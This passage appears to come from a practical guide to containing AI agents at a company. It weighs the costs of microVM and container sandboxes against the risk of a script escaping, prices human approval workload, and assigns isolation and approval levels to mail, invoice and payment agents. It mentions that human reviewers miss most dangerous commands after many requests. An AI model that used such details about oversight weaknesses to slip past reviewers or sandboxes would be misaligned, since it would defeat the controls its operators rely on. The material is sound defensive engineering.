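| Chance of an escape in a year | Expected loss avoided | Net benefit on the company's server | Net benefit on a rented machine |
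|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | $1,350 | −$10,650 | −$47,150 |
| 3% | $13,500 | $1,500 | −$35,000 |
| 30% | $135,000 | $123,000 | $86,500 |

On its own server, the company breaks even at a probability of 2.7 per cent. It can't tell whether the true probability is higher or lower, but the possible losses favour using a microVM. An unnecessary one wastes up to about $11,000 a year, while going without one costs $123,000 at the highest probability.

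Renting the machine breaks even at a probability of 10.8 per cent. If the company treats the three probabilities as equally likely, they average 11.1 per cent, which just justifies the rent. But that result depends almost entirely on the 30 per cent figure, so the company should try gVisor on its existing server before renting another machine.

#### Savings in approval time

A stronger boundary may also let the company drop some approvals. Suppose a person has to approve any unusual action by a script, such as loading a new library, and receives 200 requests a day. At 15 seconds each, the reviews take 50 minutes a day, or about 304 hours a year. At $50 an hour, that costs roughly $15,200.

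Cutting approval requests by 84 per cent, as Anthropic did, would leave eight minutes of approvals a day and save about $12,800 a year, enough to pay for the microVM's upkeep. Cursor's 40 per cent reduction would save about $6,100. Both companies achieved their reductions by adding a sandbox where there was none, so replacing a container with a microVM would probably save less. Dropping these approvals would lose little protection, because three-quarters of the requests come after the 50th, when Anthropic's testers caught only about one dangerous command in 20.

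#### Cheaper measures first

Moving the payment agent to a separate server could change the result more than any of this. An escaped script would no longer share a machine with the payment agent's credentials, so the average loss might fall to $50,000. At a 3 per cent chance of escape, the microVM would then avoid only $1,350 in expected losses a year. A small virtual server can cost less than $90 a year at 2025 prices, so the company should separate the payment agent before it spends more on isolating the scripts.

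The average loss is a poor guide if the worst case could close the company. A business that could not survive losing $1.2 million should lower its payment cap or pay for more isolation, even if doing so costs more than it is expected to save.

### Decisions for the three agents

The mail-reading agent runs no code of its own, so a microVM would add little protection. It needs a separate invoice mailbox, read-only access and a short network allowlist. A container or operating-system rules can provide enough isolation.

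The invoice-checking agent most needs a strong sandbox. The cost comparison supports the earlier choice of running each script in a new microVM, if the company's server can run microVMs. Nobody needs to approve individual scripts, because ordinary programs can check their results.

Octopus's argument largely applies to the payment agent. Limits in the payment system protect the company more than a stronger sandbox would. The company can also take from the more cautious view the idea of starting small. For the first month, the agent could prepare 200 payments a day to established suppliers, with a person approving each one. At 15 seconds each, this would again take 50 minutes. The company should include a few deliberately wrong payments to test whether the reviewer notices them, and make sure the payment system can't send them. After the first month, people should see only the exceptions,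 such as payments above $5,000 and invoices that don't match the ledger.

For other tasks, the company can adapt a method from Huang and Zhou, who sort actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. The table uses reversibility and the sensitivity of the data or money involved. If a task could fit more than one row, the company should choose the stricter row.

| Can the company undo it? | Is it sensitive? | Example | Isolation and access | Human approval |
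|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Sort public product brochures | Operating-system rules or a container | None |
| Yes | Yes | Check an invoice against the ledger | A microVM for new code, with no network and only the data it needs | Only when an independent check fails |
| No | No | Email a standard receipt to a supplier | A container, a fixed template and a list of permitted recipients | Only for changes to the template or list |
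| No | Yes | Pay an invoice | A separate server and identity, with limits that the payment system enforces | Every action during a trial, then exceptions and large amounts |
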